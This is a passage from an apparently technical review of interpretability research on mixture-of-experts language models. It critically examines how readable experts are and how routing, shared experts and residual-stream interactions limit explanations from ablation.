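| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary MoE beat the dense model and nearly matched MoE-X on coverage. Most of MoE-X's further gain in reconstruction came from ReLU, which raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829 with an ordinary router. The new router alone raised the score to 0.740, and combining it with ReLU raised it to 0.840.

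The gain also depends on how training starts. The researchers built MoE-X from copies of a trained dense model. When they trained it from scratch instead, its reconstruction score was 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model trained for longer. Width may also matter more than routing. In a preliminary study, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than MoE-X with 16,384. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

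Monet scored below the dense model on both measures. The researchers suspect that this is because its shared halves prevent experts from working independently. However, the test evaluates neurons, and Park and colleagues claim only that experts are readable.

In the language experiments, a language model labeled 1,000 neurons, and the labels were tested on new text. The small MoE-X model, with 180 million active parameters, matched an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, and the medium one did better. But the labels also show that the readable unit is the neuron, not the expert. In the small model, expert 6 contains a neuron for capitals at the start of acronyms, one for parentheses around numbers or letters, and one for contractions such as "can't". We could not tell which of these the model had detected just by knowing that expert 6 ran. The router is meant to select experts for their sparsity,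 not to sort tokens by topic. MoE-X may therefore be easier to interpret than an ordinary model, even if its routing boundaries explain nothing.

### Mixture of Wide Experts: one output coordinate per expert

In an ordinary MoE layer, every selected expert writes to the same output coordinates. Suppose two experts have equal weights of 0.5 and outputs of (2, 1) and (−2, 3). The layer's output is (0, 2), and its first coordinate is zero because the experts' contributions cancel. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving each expert its own output coordinates, which no other expert in the layer can write to. Each expert still reads the whole hidden state.

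In their language models, the hidden state has 768 entries and each layer has 768 experts, so every expert owns exactly one coordinate:

$$y_i = g_i\,u_i(h) \ \text{ if expert } i \text{ is selected}, \qquad y_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $y$ is the layer's update and $u_i(h)$ is a single number, which the expert computes with eight neurons. The router selects 38 experts per token. The readable unit is the coordinate. Each coordinate belongs to one expert, so a label for the coordinate also labels the expert's output. The routing boundary could therefore be explanatory in this design.

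On an artificial task, an informative router was not enough to keep hidden causes apart in the output, but separate coordinates helped. Each example had one of 32 hidden causes, which the model had to infer from a noisy pattern in order to predict another pattern. Ordinary MoE and the new design predicted equally well, and their routers reflected the cause about equally well, with roughly 3.0 of a possible 3.5 nats of information. But each coordinate in the new design was associated with fewer causes, and removing an expert's coordinates affected predictions for a narrower set of causes.

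A related experiment shows that training settings affect whether the router carries information about the hidden groups in the data. With 16 groups and no load-balancing penalty, the model rebuilt 97.3% of its inputs exactly, but its router carried almost no information about each input's group (0.01 nats out of a possible 2.8). A light penalty raised this to 1.56 nats, while a penalty 500 times stronger gave only 0.31.

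For the main comparison, Mankash and colleagues trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. A language model described each coordinate from 20 passages where its value was among the highest, then scored the description on 20 others. This gives a raw score $r$ between 0 and 1. Vague descriptions fit almost anything, so the researchers also scored each set of passages against a description written for another coordinate, which gives $q$, and calculated

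$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

| What they described | Raw score | Score with another coordinate's description | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model's coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary MoE's coordinates | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| Wide-expert coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| SAE features of the dense model | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |

The descriptions of the wide experts fit no better than those for the ordinary MoE model, but they were much less interchangeable. Randomly rotating the coordinates reduced specificity from 0.523 to 0.384, so the trained coordinates are more readable than arbitrary directions.

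The score of 0.268 doesn't measure how readable ordinary experts are, because each coordinate in an ordinary MoE layer sums contributions from 38 experts and the test includes no descriptions of individual experts. The new design also leaves at least 730 of 768 coordinates at zero for every token, which might make the coordinates more distinctive regardless of what writes to them. Keeping only the 38 largest coordinates of the dense model would be a useful control. The test also uses only the highest values, so it doesn't measure what an expert contributes when its output is strongly negative.

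Two case studies link labels to the model's behavior. For the prompt "A right angle is 90", the model predicted "degrees" with a probability of 0.715. The researchers found four active coordinates with labels about numbers and measurement, and set them to zero. This lowered the score for "degrees" far more than removing random groups of coordinates from the same layers did, but the probability fell only to 0.670.

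In the other case, they stored seven coordinate values from the start of a refusal and added them to 100 hazardous requests, each followed by the words "I am". Every time, the next word became one associated with refusal. However, six of the seven coordinates have labels about function words and negation, so the labels predict "I am not" better than they predict a refusal. The researchers did not test how the answers continued.

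These models are small, with 274 million parameters, and the readability scores come from one trained model per design. The separation also holds only within a single layer's update, because attention and later layers can mix the coordinates again.

### Do experts keep their meaning in combination?

An expert can look monosemantic on its own and still be part of a code that spans several experts. *Interpretable by Construction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to build small, readable experts from the ideas behind PEER and Monet. A commenter warned that two units could represent three concepts. The first unit alone could mean "dog", the second alone "cat", and both together "bird". Someone who labeled each unit separately would then miss the concept "bird".

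The author proposed to look for this by taking pairs of experts that often run together and comparing their joint activity with the product of their separate activities. If experts 1 and 2 are independent, then

$$P(1 \text{ and } 2 \text{ active}) = P(1 \text{ active}) \times P(2 \text{ active})$$

Suppose dogs, cats and birds each account for 1% of tokens. Each expert is then active on 2% of tokens. If the experts were independent, two of them would be active together on 0.04% of tokens, but they are actually active together on 1%, 25 times as often.

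The comparison can mislead in both directions, though. An expert for medical terms and one for Latin word endings would often run together without forming a code. Conversely, if birds made up 0.04% of tokens and dogs and cats 1.96% each, the experts would look independent, but "bird" would still be hidden in their combination. Monet's experts also can't be independent, whatever they represent, because its routers select halves of experts rather than whole ones.

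The author also suggested checking whether pairs have more distinct meanings than their separate activities predict, which is closer to what we need to know. One could label each expert alone, predict from the two labels what text activates both, and count how often the prediction fails. None of the three papers includes such a test among its main results. The post's author reports groups of experts that specialize in areas such as code and biomedical text, but does not yet report any single experts that are monosemantic.

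### What readable designs cost

Designers of readable models usually compare them with dense models, but an ordinary MoE model is the more relevant baseline for anyone choosing between MoE designs.

| Design | Measure | Readable design | Dense model | Ordinary MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, vertical, 1.4B | Average accuracy on eight tests (higher is better) | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.502 |
| MoE-X, small | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 19.42 | 22.83 | 18.36 |
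| MoE-X, medium | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 14.78 | 17.19 | 15.43 |
| Wide experts | Loss in nats (lower is better) | 2.417 | 2.452 | 2.220 |

Monet loses little performance relative to a dense model, though the vertical version trails at all three sizes that Park and colleagues trained. The ordinary MoE in that row is OLMoE after the same number of training tokens. It has about the same number of active parameters as Monet but five times as many in total. Monet also gives up the main benefit of MoE, which is saving computation, because it computes all 512 first halves for every token and multiplies most of them by zero.

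MoE-X is about level with ordinary MoE, ahead at one size and behind at the other. Its lead over GPT-2 is less meaningful, because the small MoE-X model uses 180 million parameters per token while GPT-2 Small uses 124 million.

The model with wide experts has the largest increase in loss. Its loss is 0.197 nats higher than the ordinary MoE model's, which means it gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. A small part of this gap may come from the ordinary model's 3% more computation and 33% more parameters.

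### What success would imply

If any of these designs works, its boundaries can explain behavior, which is the weakest of the three readings of "implies". Monet's programming-language results come closest to showing this, because routing records predicted which skill would fail and the other skills remained. The results satisfy the intervention test for groups of experts, but they don't satisfy the description and economy tests for single experts.

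The same success counts against the claim that explanation follows from the architecture. Ordinary MoE models also have routers and fixed boundaries, so if those were sufficient, the extra design work would add little. In the hidden-cause task, two designs had equally informative routers, but only one separated the causes in its output.

This evidence counts against the stronger claim but does not refute it. Deletions in OLMoE also harmed the target subject more than others, and ordinary MoE beat the dense model on the chess measures without being designed for interpretability. The chess result is consistent with Herbst and colleagues' claim that sparse routing alone makes neurons easier to read, but it does not show whether the expert containing those neurons has a single function.

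## Whether an expert holds one function or many unrelated features

Suppose a layer represents 16,000 features, and the router always sends tokens with a given feature to the same 8 of 128 experts. If the features are spread evenly across the experts, each expert handles 16,000 × 8 / 128 = 1,000 of them. The layer could represent at most 128 / 8 = 16 features if each expert handled only one.

The sets of experts can still differ, because there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128. If each feature's set is random, 59% of pairs of features share no experts. The full set can therefore identify a feature precisely even though no single expert does.

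Real routing is more complicated, because a token has many features at once and the router scores them together. But the numbers are realistic. One public SAE for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 features for a layer with 32 experts, 4 of which run on each token. That works out to 16,384 features per expert, though the figure depends on the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose.

Each expert in an ordinary MoE model must therefore hold many features, but the number of features doesn't determine whether they are related. A short label could describe an expert that holds a thousand features about plants, but not one that holds a thousand features picked at random, even if each feature had its own neuron.

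### Related or unrelated features

In *RouterInterp*, Ilya Lasy, Nora Yinuo Cai and Kola Ayonrinde set out two hypotheses about how experts specialize. Both concern micro-domains, which are fine-grained categories of text such as anatomy or a particular grammatical construction. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, similar micro-domains share an expert, so a medical expert might handle anatomy, diseases and surgery. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, an expert handles largely unrelated micro-domains. The hypotheses differ only when there are more micro-domains than experts, as in any ordinary language model.

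Lasy and colleagues favor superposed specialization and give two reasons to expect it. One is that unrelated features interfere with each other less often. Suppose an expert makes an error whenever two features that share a neuron are both present. If disease names and anatomical terms occur together on one token in a thousand, while disease names and electronic components do so on one in a million, the second pairing causes a thousandth as many errors. Training should therefore push unrelated features into the same expert, which can then perform several separate computations with the same neurons.

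This argument is based only on the disadvantage of features sharing neurons. Related features may also need similar processing, which an expert that handles them together has to learn only once. The disadvantage disappears if an expert has enough neurons to give each feature its own. So the argument is a reason to expect some mixing of unrelated features, but not to expect mixing to be more common than grouping related ones.

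The other reason is load balancing over small batches, which Wang and colleagues also thought could discourage experts from specializing in whole subjects. This effect is weaker when each batch mixes subjects. In a layer that sends each token to one of four experts, one expert could process all the medical text without penalty if medical text made up a quarter of every batch.

Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE's batches of 4 million tokens are less than a millionth of its training data. But the variety in a batch depends on how many documents it contains rather than on its share of the training data. A batch of that size could hold a thousand documents of 4,000 tokens each, which would normally cover many subjects. The argument is therefore weak for OLMoE, unless its developers balanced the load over smaller parts of each batch. It also counts only against experts that specialize in whole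 subjects. An expert that processed verbs in texts on every subject would avoid the penalty and still have one function.

### Counting the topics behind an expert's selection

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues looked for the SAE features that make the router select each expert. If the layer selects $k$ experts, let $\tau_i$ be the $k$-th highest score among all experts except expert $i$. The routing margin is

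$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

and the router selects expert $i$ when the margin is positive. In the earlier example with $k = 2$ and scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, expert 3 has to beat a score of 1, so its margin is −0.9. A feature that adds 1 to its score would get it selected.

The researchers estimated how much each active feature contributes to the margin:

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f^\top \nabla m_i$$

Here $z_f$ is the feature's activation, $d_f$ is its direction in the hidden state, and $\nabla m_i$ measures how the margin responds to small changes in the hidden state. For each expert, they ranked features by how much larger their positive contributions were when the router selected that expert than when it didn't. They then assigned each feature to at most one expert and kept the top 20 features per expert.

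A language model described each feature based on the text that activated it most strongly. The researchers converted the descriptions into vectors that reflect their meaning, grouped these into about 50 clusters, and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

| Case | Clusters occupied by 20 features |
|---|---|
| All features in one domain | 1 |
| OLMoE, layer 15 (average) | 10.8 |
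| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 (average) | 11.3 |
| Random assignment to 50 equal clusters | 16.6 |
| A separate cluster for every feature | 20 |

The figure expected from random assignment is $50(1 - 0.98^{20})$, or about 16.6, because each cluster has a 2% chance of receiving any given feature. The measured averages are far above 1, so the features that select a typical expert don't share a narrow topic. The averages are also below 16.6, from which Lasy and colleagues infer that experts keep some thematic coherence.

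That inference depends on the clusters being equal in size. If five of the 50 clusters held half of the features, random assignment would fill only about 13.4 clusters. If those five held 70%, it would fill about 10.4, fewer than either model's average. The researchers could settle this by shuffling the selected features among the experts and counting again. Until then, the result is better evidence against single-topic experts than for partial coherence.

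Predicting exactly one cluster is also too strict a test of the domain hypothesis, which defines a domain as containing several micro-domains. Anatomy, diseases and surgery could easily fall into three of the 50 clusters, and a medical expert might then score 3 or 5. A score of 11 would be harder to explain this way, but the gap between prediction and result is smaller than it appears in the table.

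The count also ignores how the features divide among the clusters. An expert with ten features about chemistry and ten unrelated ones occupies 11 clusters. So does an expert with nine pairs of related features and two single ones. The first has a main topic with exceptions, while the second has no main topic. A measure that Mankash and colleagues use for a different purpose would separate them:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c \log p_c\Big)$$

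This gives the effective number of clusters, where $p_c$ is the share of an expert's features in cluster $c$. The number is about 6.3 for the expert with a main topic and 10.7 for the other. Weighting each feature by how often it leads the router to select the expert would improve the measure, because an expert could be selected mostly for one topic and still have many features for rare exceptions.

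Assigning each feature to only one expert may exaggerate the variety within an expert. If two experts both specialize in medicine, each medical feature can be listed under only one of them, so the other's list is filled out with features that are less important to it. The rule is better suited to finding what distinguishes experts than to finding everything an expert does.

### How far the result depends on the autoencoders

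All of these counts treat SAE features as the layer's real micro-domains. But an SAE may split one concept into many narrow features, whose descriptions may then fall into different clusters. The SAEs also lose information. At the OLMoE layer in the cluster test, the SAE left 22% of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, the worst result among the four layers that the researchers trained SAEs on. The SAEs also describe the residual stream before the layer's attention step, whereas the router reads it afterwards, so they miss whatever context attention adds.

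Even so, the SAE features carry a lot of information about routing. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers that used them to predict whether the router would select each expert had an average F1 score of 0.73. Classifiers that used the same number of the hidden state's largest entries scored 0.59, and predictions from the current token alone scored 0.30. But in layer 16, where the SAE reconstructed the hidden states worst, the features scored 0.44, below the 0.56 for the hidden state's largest entries.

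Lasy and colleagues also found that predictions usually improve when the classifier can use more features per token. In layer 20, the score rose from 0.28 with one feature to 0.79 with 128. They consider this consistent with polysemantic experts, but it is equally consistent with experts that have one broad topic. Recognizing medical text, for example, may require many features, and a token's single strongest feature may have nothing to do with the text's subject.

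In a check without SAEs, the researchers ran about 10 million tokens through gpt-oss-20b from 16 parts of the Pile, including scientific papers, legal documents and computer code. For each expert, they divided each part's share of the expert's tokens by its share of the whole sample. Most ratios were close to 1, although a few experts had much higher ratios for code or scientific papers. Experts for whole subjects therefore seem to be rare in this model. But the Pile is divided by source, so an expert for citations or for brackets could receive tokens evenly from many parts and still have a single function.

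It can be hard to tell whether an expert has one function or many unrelated features. Lasy and colleagues picked an expert at random from layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, and its description covers words for injuries such as "bruised", code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names such as Leica, and electronic components such as diodes. These topics have almost nothing in common. Yet several of the examples are fragments of longer words, including "bruis", "abras" and "haemat", so part of the expert's function might be to complete unusual words. The researchers leave open whether experts group tokens that have similar meanings or tokens that need similar processing. The cluster test can't distinguish between these, because it compares descriptions of what activates each feature and doesn't examine the expert's output.

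### Predicting selection from an explanation

If an expert has many unrelated triggers, an explanation that lists them should predict its selection better than one that names a single theme. Lasy and colleagues used a language model to write such explanations. For each of 45 features per expert, they gave the model passages where the feature was active and the router selected the expert, and passages where the feature was active but the router didn't. The model then combined the patterns it found into one description.

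A second language model used the description to judge 100 new passages for each expert, 15 in which the expert had run and 85 in which it had not. The researchers tested several other kinds of explanation in the same way, including labels made with the method of Herbst and colleagues.

| Basis of the explanation | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Passages grouped by SAE feature | 0.49 | 0.60 |
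| Passages with the highest routing weights | 0.42 | – |
| Passages with the largest expert output (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| The 100 tokens most often sent to the expert, without a written description | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The best explanations are informative but far from complete. For gpt-oss-20b, one version had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. In a typical test of 100 passages, the scorer would accept about 10 of the 15 passages where the expert ran and about 11 of the 85 where it didn't. The scorer seems adequate, since it agreed with human raters on 86% of 150 sampled judgments, while the raters agreed with each other on 81%.

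These scores show that breaking routing down into many features helps, but they are weaker evidence that the features are unrelated. A list of anatomy, diseases and surgery would also predict a medical expert's selection better than the word "medicine", because the list is more precise. The descriptions themselves are stronger evidence of unrelated triggers, since they combine items such as code directives with spices and herbs.

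The explanations also become long. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description but only 0.03 to the score. A long list of triggers can partly pass the description test, but it does badly on economy because someone who knows the expert ran still can't tell which trigger was responsible.

### Superposition in toy experts

Herbst and colleagues expected experts to have cleaner neurons partly because of toy models. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained small networks to compress lists of artificial features and then restore them. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The router sends the list $x$ to $k$ experts, and each one compresses it to $m$ numbers and reconstructs it:

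$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}\big(W^\top W x + b\big)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the expert stores one feature. Its length is about 1 if the expert stores the feature fully and 0 if the expert ignores it. The sum of the squared entries of $W$, $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, therefore counts the stored features, and dividing it by $m$ gives the number of features per dimension. Any value above 1 means superposition. For example, three features at 120 degrees in a plane give 3/2 = 1.5. The value for a whole MoE layer is the average over its experts, weighted by how much the router uses each one.

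They compared one dense model with three MoE models that have the same number of expert parameters. All four had to restore 100 features.

| Model | Experts | Active experts | Dimensions per expert | Routing sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | 20 | – |
| MoE | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| MoE | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| MoE | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the ratio fell as the number of experts rose. The MoE models stayed near one feature per dimension. The researchers' explanation is that a feature competes for space only with other features in the same expert.

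Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that sparser routing reduces superposition, but this comparison barely varies routing sparsity. The model with 20 experts had the least superposition, yet its routing was no sparser than that of the model with four. The two models differed in the number and size of their experts. Other experiments did vary routing sparsity and also showed less superposition, but those networks had only two or three features and at most three experts.

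However, the dense model reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. It could use 20 dimensions for each input, while the MoE models could use only 4 or 5. It also stored more features in total, so the toy experts are cleaner partly because they store less.

Which features an expert stored without superposition depended heavily on initialization. In one experiment with four experts and 20 features, each router row initially favored one feature. After training, each expert stored that feature, and only that feature, without superposition. When each expert started with five random features instead, it stored only the most important one or few of them without superposition. When all features were equally important, the experts kept all of them in superposition.

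A larger experiment involved training 100 models with 10 experts each from an ordinary random start, and another 100 in which each expert began with its own group of features.

| Features the expert stored without superposition | Experts, random start | Experts, assigned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 or more | 14 | 56 |

Each expert had 10 dimensions, but it stored an average of 0.7 features cleanly after a random start and 1.0 after an assigned one. These experts also handled much more than their clean features. After a random start, an expert with one such feature handled 67% of the inputs that contained only that feature, 18% of those that also contained other features, and about 10% of inputs overall.

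Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean only a lack of superposition, so an expert that stored five features in five perpendicular directions would count as fully monosemantic whatever the features were. Their artificial features are also independent of one another. The toy models can therefore show that features within an expert interfere less with one another, but not that those features are related. If anything, the effect of initialization suggests that features can end up in the same expert by accident.

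Evidence from small language models is even less direct. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a five-layer dense model and a five-layer MoE model on scientific papers, code and stories. They then trained a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reconstructs the activations of both models from one set of features. They found 3,226 features specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the MoE model. They describe the MoE model's representations as more specialized, but the features specific to it were active more often than the shared ones, which is unexpected for narrow features. They did not examine what the features meant.

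### Clean neurons in a mixed expert

The probing results of Herbst and colleagues concern single neurons. Suppose one expert has separate neurons for anatomy, diseases, surgery and drug doses, and another has separate neurons for bruises, diodes, brand names and semicolons. A probe that looks for the best neuron for each concept would give both experts perfect scores, but only the first has a single subject, medicine. An expert can also have a single subject when its neurons are polysemantic, for example if every neuron responds to a mixture of anatomy, diseases and surgery.

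Cleaner neurons are therefore compatible with superposed specialization. Lasy and colleagues suggest that superposed specialization may even encourage cleaner neurons. Unrelated features rarely appear on the same token, so an expert that combines them can represent each one with little interference. The probes would then find clean neurons because the router had sent unrelated topics to the same expert rather than separating them.

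In Mankash and colleagues' tests, the output coordinates of an ordinary MoE layer had low specificity. This doesn't contradict the probing results either, because those coordinates mix the outputs of many experts.

The disagreement begins when Herbst and colleagues extend their claims from neurons to experts. They take from earlier research on routing the premise that each expert receives a coherent family of inputs, and their probes don't test it. The cluster test counts against this premise if "coherent" means similar in topic. They also say they don't consider experts entirely monosemantic, so the dispute is about whether a short label captures most of what an expert does.

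The two teams' results seem to conflict on that question. Most labels scored above 0.8 in Herbst and colleagues' own test, but labels made with their method averaged only 0.31 for OLMoE in the routing test, slightly below a simple list of tokens. Labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts scored zero because they were too narrow. The first test used only experts' strongest outputs, while the second used ordinary routing, a more realistic balance and a stricter scorer.

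Both results could be correct if experts have one strong function and many weak ones. Suppose an expert runs on 125,000 tokens, and its output has a length of 10 on the 5,000 tokens that fit its label and a length of 1 on the rest. The label then covers only 4% of the tokens but 81% of the total squared length of the expert's output. It would look nearly useless in a test based on routing but accurate in a test based on output. Neither team reports how much of an expert's total output its label covers, although researchers could measure this with existing models.

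Experiments that remove experts don't settle the question either. If a model stops refusing harmful requests when researchers switch off a few experts, those experts take part in refusals, but as Lasy and colleagues point out, they may also do other things.

### An experiment that could decide

A task whose hidden causes are known would avoid the need for SAEs. Mankash and colleagues' task has 32 causes in eight broader domains, but the models also had 32 experts per layer, so no expert had to handle more than one cause. A version with 1,024 causes in 32 domains would force each of 32 experts to handle many causes. Researchers could remove one expert at a time, record how much the loss rises for each cause, and calculate $N_{\text{eff}}$ for causes and for domains.

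If one expert runs per example and the work is spread evenly, each expert should handle about 32 causes. Nearly all of them would come from one domain under the domain hypothesis, but they would come from about 20 domains if the router grouped causes at random. The same task could test why experts mix unrelated causes. Training on batches from one domain at a time would show the effect of load balancing, and changing how often related causes occur together would show the effect of interference.

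Such a task can show what training tends to produce, but not what the experts in an existing language model do. To learn that, researchers would need a random sample of the tokens that the router sends to an expert, rather than the tokens for which the expert's output is strongest. For each token, they would remove the expert and record how the next-word probabilities change. They would then group the tokens twice, once by the meaning of the surrounding text and once by the change that removal causes. As baselines, they would use tokens shuffled among experts and random groups of neurons from a dense model.

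An expert that specializes in one domain would receive similar texts and make related changes. An expert that performs one operation, such as closing brackets, could receive many kinds of text but make only one kind of change, and the cluster test would wrongly count it as a mixture. If an expert made unrelated changes for different kinds of text, it would hold several functions, even if its neurons were clean.

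## What a boundary separates when all experts share the residual stream

The effect of removing an expert depends on the rest of the model as well as on the expert, and the layer equation shows how much of the model lies outside the expert's boundary. Many recent models have shared experts, which run on every token. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, write their outputs as a separate sum. With that sum included, the residual stream after the layer is

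$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \sum_{m} E^{\text{shared}}_m(h) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(h)$$

The boundary around expert $i$ encloses the weights that compute $E_i$, and the router determines whether the expert's term appears in the last sum. The experts share everything else. They all receive the same $h$, including the part that the router can't read. Even the weight $g_i$ usually depends on other experts' scores. In the earlier example, scores of 2 and 1 gave the two selected experts weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the second score rose to 2, the first expert's weight would fall to 0.5, even though its own score and output stayed the same.

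Attention carries information across the boundary in both directions. The vector that an expert receives contains information from earlier tokens, and later attention layers can pass the expert's output to the tokens that follow. An expert that runs on "Paris" can therefore influence a word 50 tokens later, where the router may not select it. A list of the experts that ran on one token leaves out those that influenced it only through attention.

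Normalization also connects experts that otherwise have nothing in common. Before each layer, it typically divides the whole vector by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose the stream is (1, 1), which has a root mean square of 1. An expert adds 6 to the second entry, making the stream (1, 7), which has a root mean square of 5. The next layer receives the first entry as 0.2 instead of 1, although the expert never wrote to it. Each of the wide experts that Mankash and colleagues designed has its own output coordinate, but rescaling the whole vector would still link those coordinates.

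Every later layer and router then works on the summed result, so one expert's output can change which experts run next.

### Always-on experts

Developers add shared experts to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialize. Li and colleagues tested how the two kinds divide the work. They trained two models, each with 498 million parameters, of which each token uses 121 million. Both models have 66 experts per layer and run 8 on each token, but in one of them 2 of the 8 are shared.

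Removing a shared expert raised perplexity far more than removing a routed one at three points in training. Part of that difference is expected, because a shared expert acts on every token, while a routed expert in this model acts on an average of 6 tokens in 64. Even if the two were equally important for each token they processed, removing the shared one would do about 11 times as much damage.

A second test avoids this problem. The researchers replaced the router with a random choice of experts, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this raised perplexity much less in the model with shared experts. They also sampled 256 sets of experts for each token, using the router's own probabilities, and measured how much the layer's output varied:

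$$V = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{m=1}^{256} \frac{\lVert \hat{y}_m - \bar{y} \rVert^2}{\lVert \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_m$ is the output with the $m$-th set of experts and $\bar{y}$ is the average output. Shared experts reduced $V$ about tenfold. This could happen even if the routed experts did not change. If their outputs are (1, 1) for one set and (1, −1) for another, $V$ is 1. A shared expert that adds (9, 0) to both outputs lowers $V$ to 0.01, because the same variation is now small relative to the whole output.

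The models are small, and the shared experts have a built-in advantage because they enter the sum at full weight, while the weights of the selected routed experts add up to less than one. Still, in a model like this, a perfect explanation of the routed experts would leave out much of what each layer writes to the residual stream. Researchers could also describe the shared experts, but routing records wouldn't help, because these experts run on every input.

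### Adding to the stream without adding to behavior

The residual stream is a sum, but behavior need not be a sum of expert contributions, because later layers can combine those contributions nonlinearly. Suppose two experts in different layers write $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ to the stream in the same direction. A unit in a later layer computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is zero unless $a + b$ exceeds 1, so removing either expert's contribution turns the unit off.

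| Experts present | Sum in the stream | Output of the later unit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing either expert lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole effect. The two effects sum to 2, but removing both experts lowers the output by only 1. Although the experts' contributions to the stream add exactly, their effects on the output don't, because the later unit responds to $a$ only when $b$ is also present.

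Removing experts one at a time can also understate their importance. If the later unit computes the smaller of $a + b$ and 1, either expert is enough on its own. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each looks useless, but removing both lowers it to 0.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this kind of dependence with an interaction term. For two experts it is

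$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

where $Y_{10}$ is the output with only the first expert present, and so on. The term is 1 when the output needs both experts, −1 when either is enough and 0 when their effects simply add.

The second derivative, used earlier to measure dependence between parts, misses the interaction in the ReLU example. When both experts write 1, the unit is above its threshold and outputs $a + b - 1$, so the second derivative is 0. The interaction appears only when a change is large enough to cross the threshold. A researcher who nudges the experts and one who removes them could therefore disagree about whether the experts are independent.

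Vaidvanathan and colleagues study activation patching, a common experiment in which researchers replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt. Researchers can either remove the component's contribution from the run on the original prompt or add it to the run on the other prompt. In the ReLU example, removing $a$ when both experts are present has an effect of 1, but adding it when neither is present has an effect of 0. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two effects is exactly the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around every component.

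They then used both methods to rank attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) by importance in dense language models. When the two prompts differed by a single word, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. The prompts were less similar in a task where GPT-2 medium had to finish a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, and the correlation there was only 0.15. These correlations from dense models don't measure how strongly experts interact. But the argument requires only a residual stream and nonlinear later layers, and MoE models have both.

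Other results on the same task show that single removals can be misleading. GPT-2 small has heads that copy the right name and backup heads that take over if the main ones fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing eleven main and backup heads one at a time lowered the model's preference for the right name by a total of 0.67, while removing them all together lowered it by 1.30. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads did less damage than replacing those of the 26 heads known to perform the task. However, the effects of removing a random set of heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* were roughly additive. The interactions may therefore be concentrated among components that do related work, which would make them easier to find.

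The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint effect among the parts that produce it by adding them in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the result. In the ReLU example, the first expert added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each gets 0.5, and the shares sum to the true total. But when either expert is enough on its own, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each again gets 0.5. The shares are correct in both cases, but we can't tell from them whether removing one expert would destroy the behavior or leave it intact.

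### Direct and downstream effects

An expert can influence the next word in two ways. Its output can stay in the residual stream until the model scores the possible next words (its direct effect), and it can change what later layers compute (its downstream effect).

An expert's direct effect and the effect of removing it can be very different. If the model's final step reads only the later unit in the ReLU example, both experts have a direct effect of zero, yet the output disappears when either is missing. An expert can also add 1 to a word's score directly and cause a later layer to subtract 0.8. Its direct effect is then 1, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2.

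Herbst and colleagues checked their labels with an attribution test that measures only an expert's direct effect. When they find that an expert promotes "room" after "the elephant in the", they mean that it directly raises the score for "room", but later layers may amplify or cancel this effect. In OLMoE, 11 more layers follow layer 4 but only one follows layer 14, so the direct effect is probably a better guide to the total effect in layer 14 than in layer 4.

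How far an expert moves the stream isn't a reliable guide to the harm from removing it, either. Engmann and colleagues found that removing one expert from OLMoE displaced the stream about 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first. The displacement grew by a comparable amount in Qwen1.5-MoE, but the harm was not as concentrated in late layers as in OLMoE.

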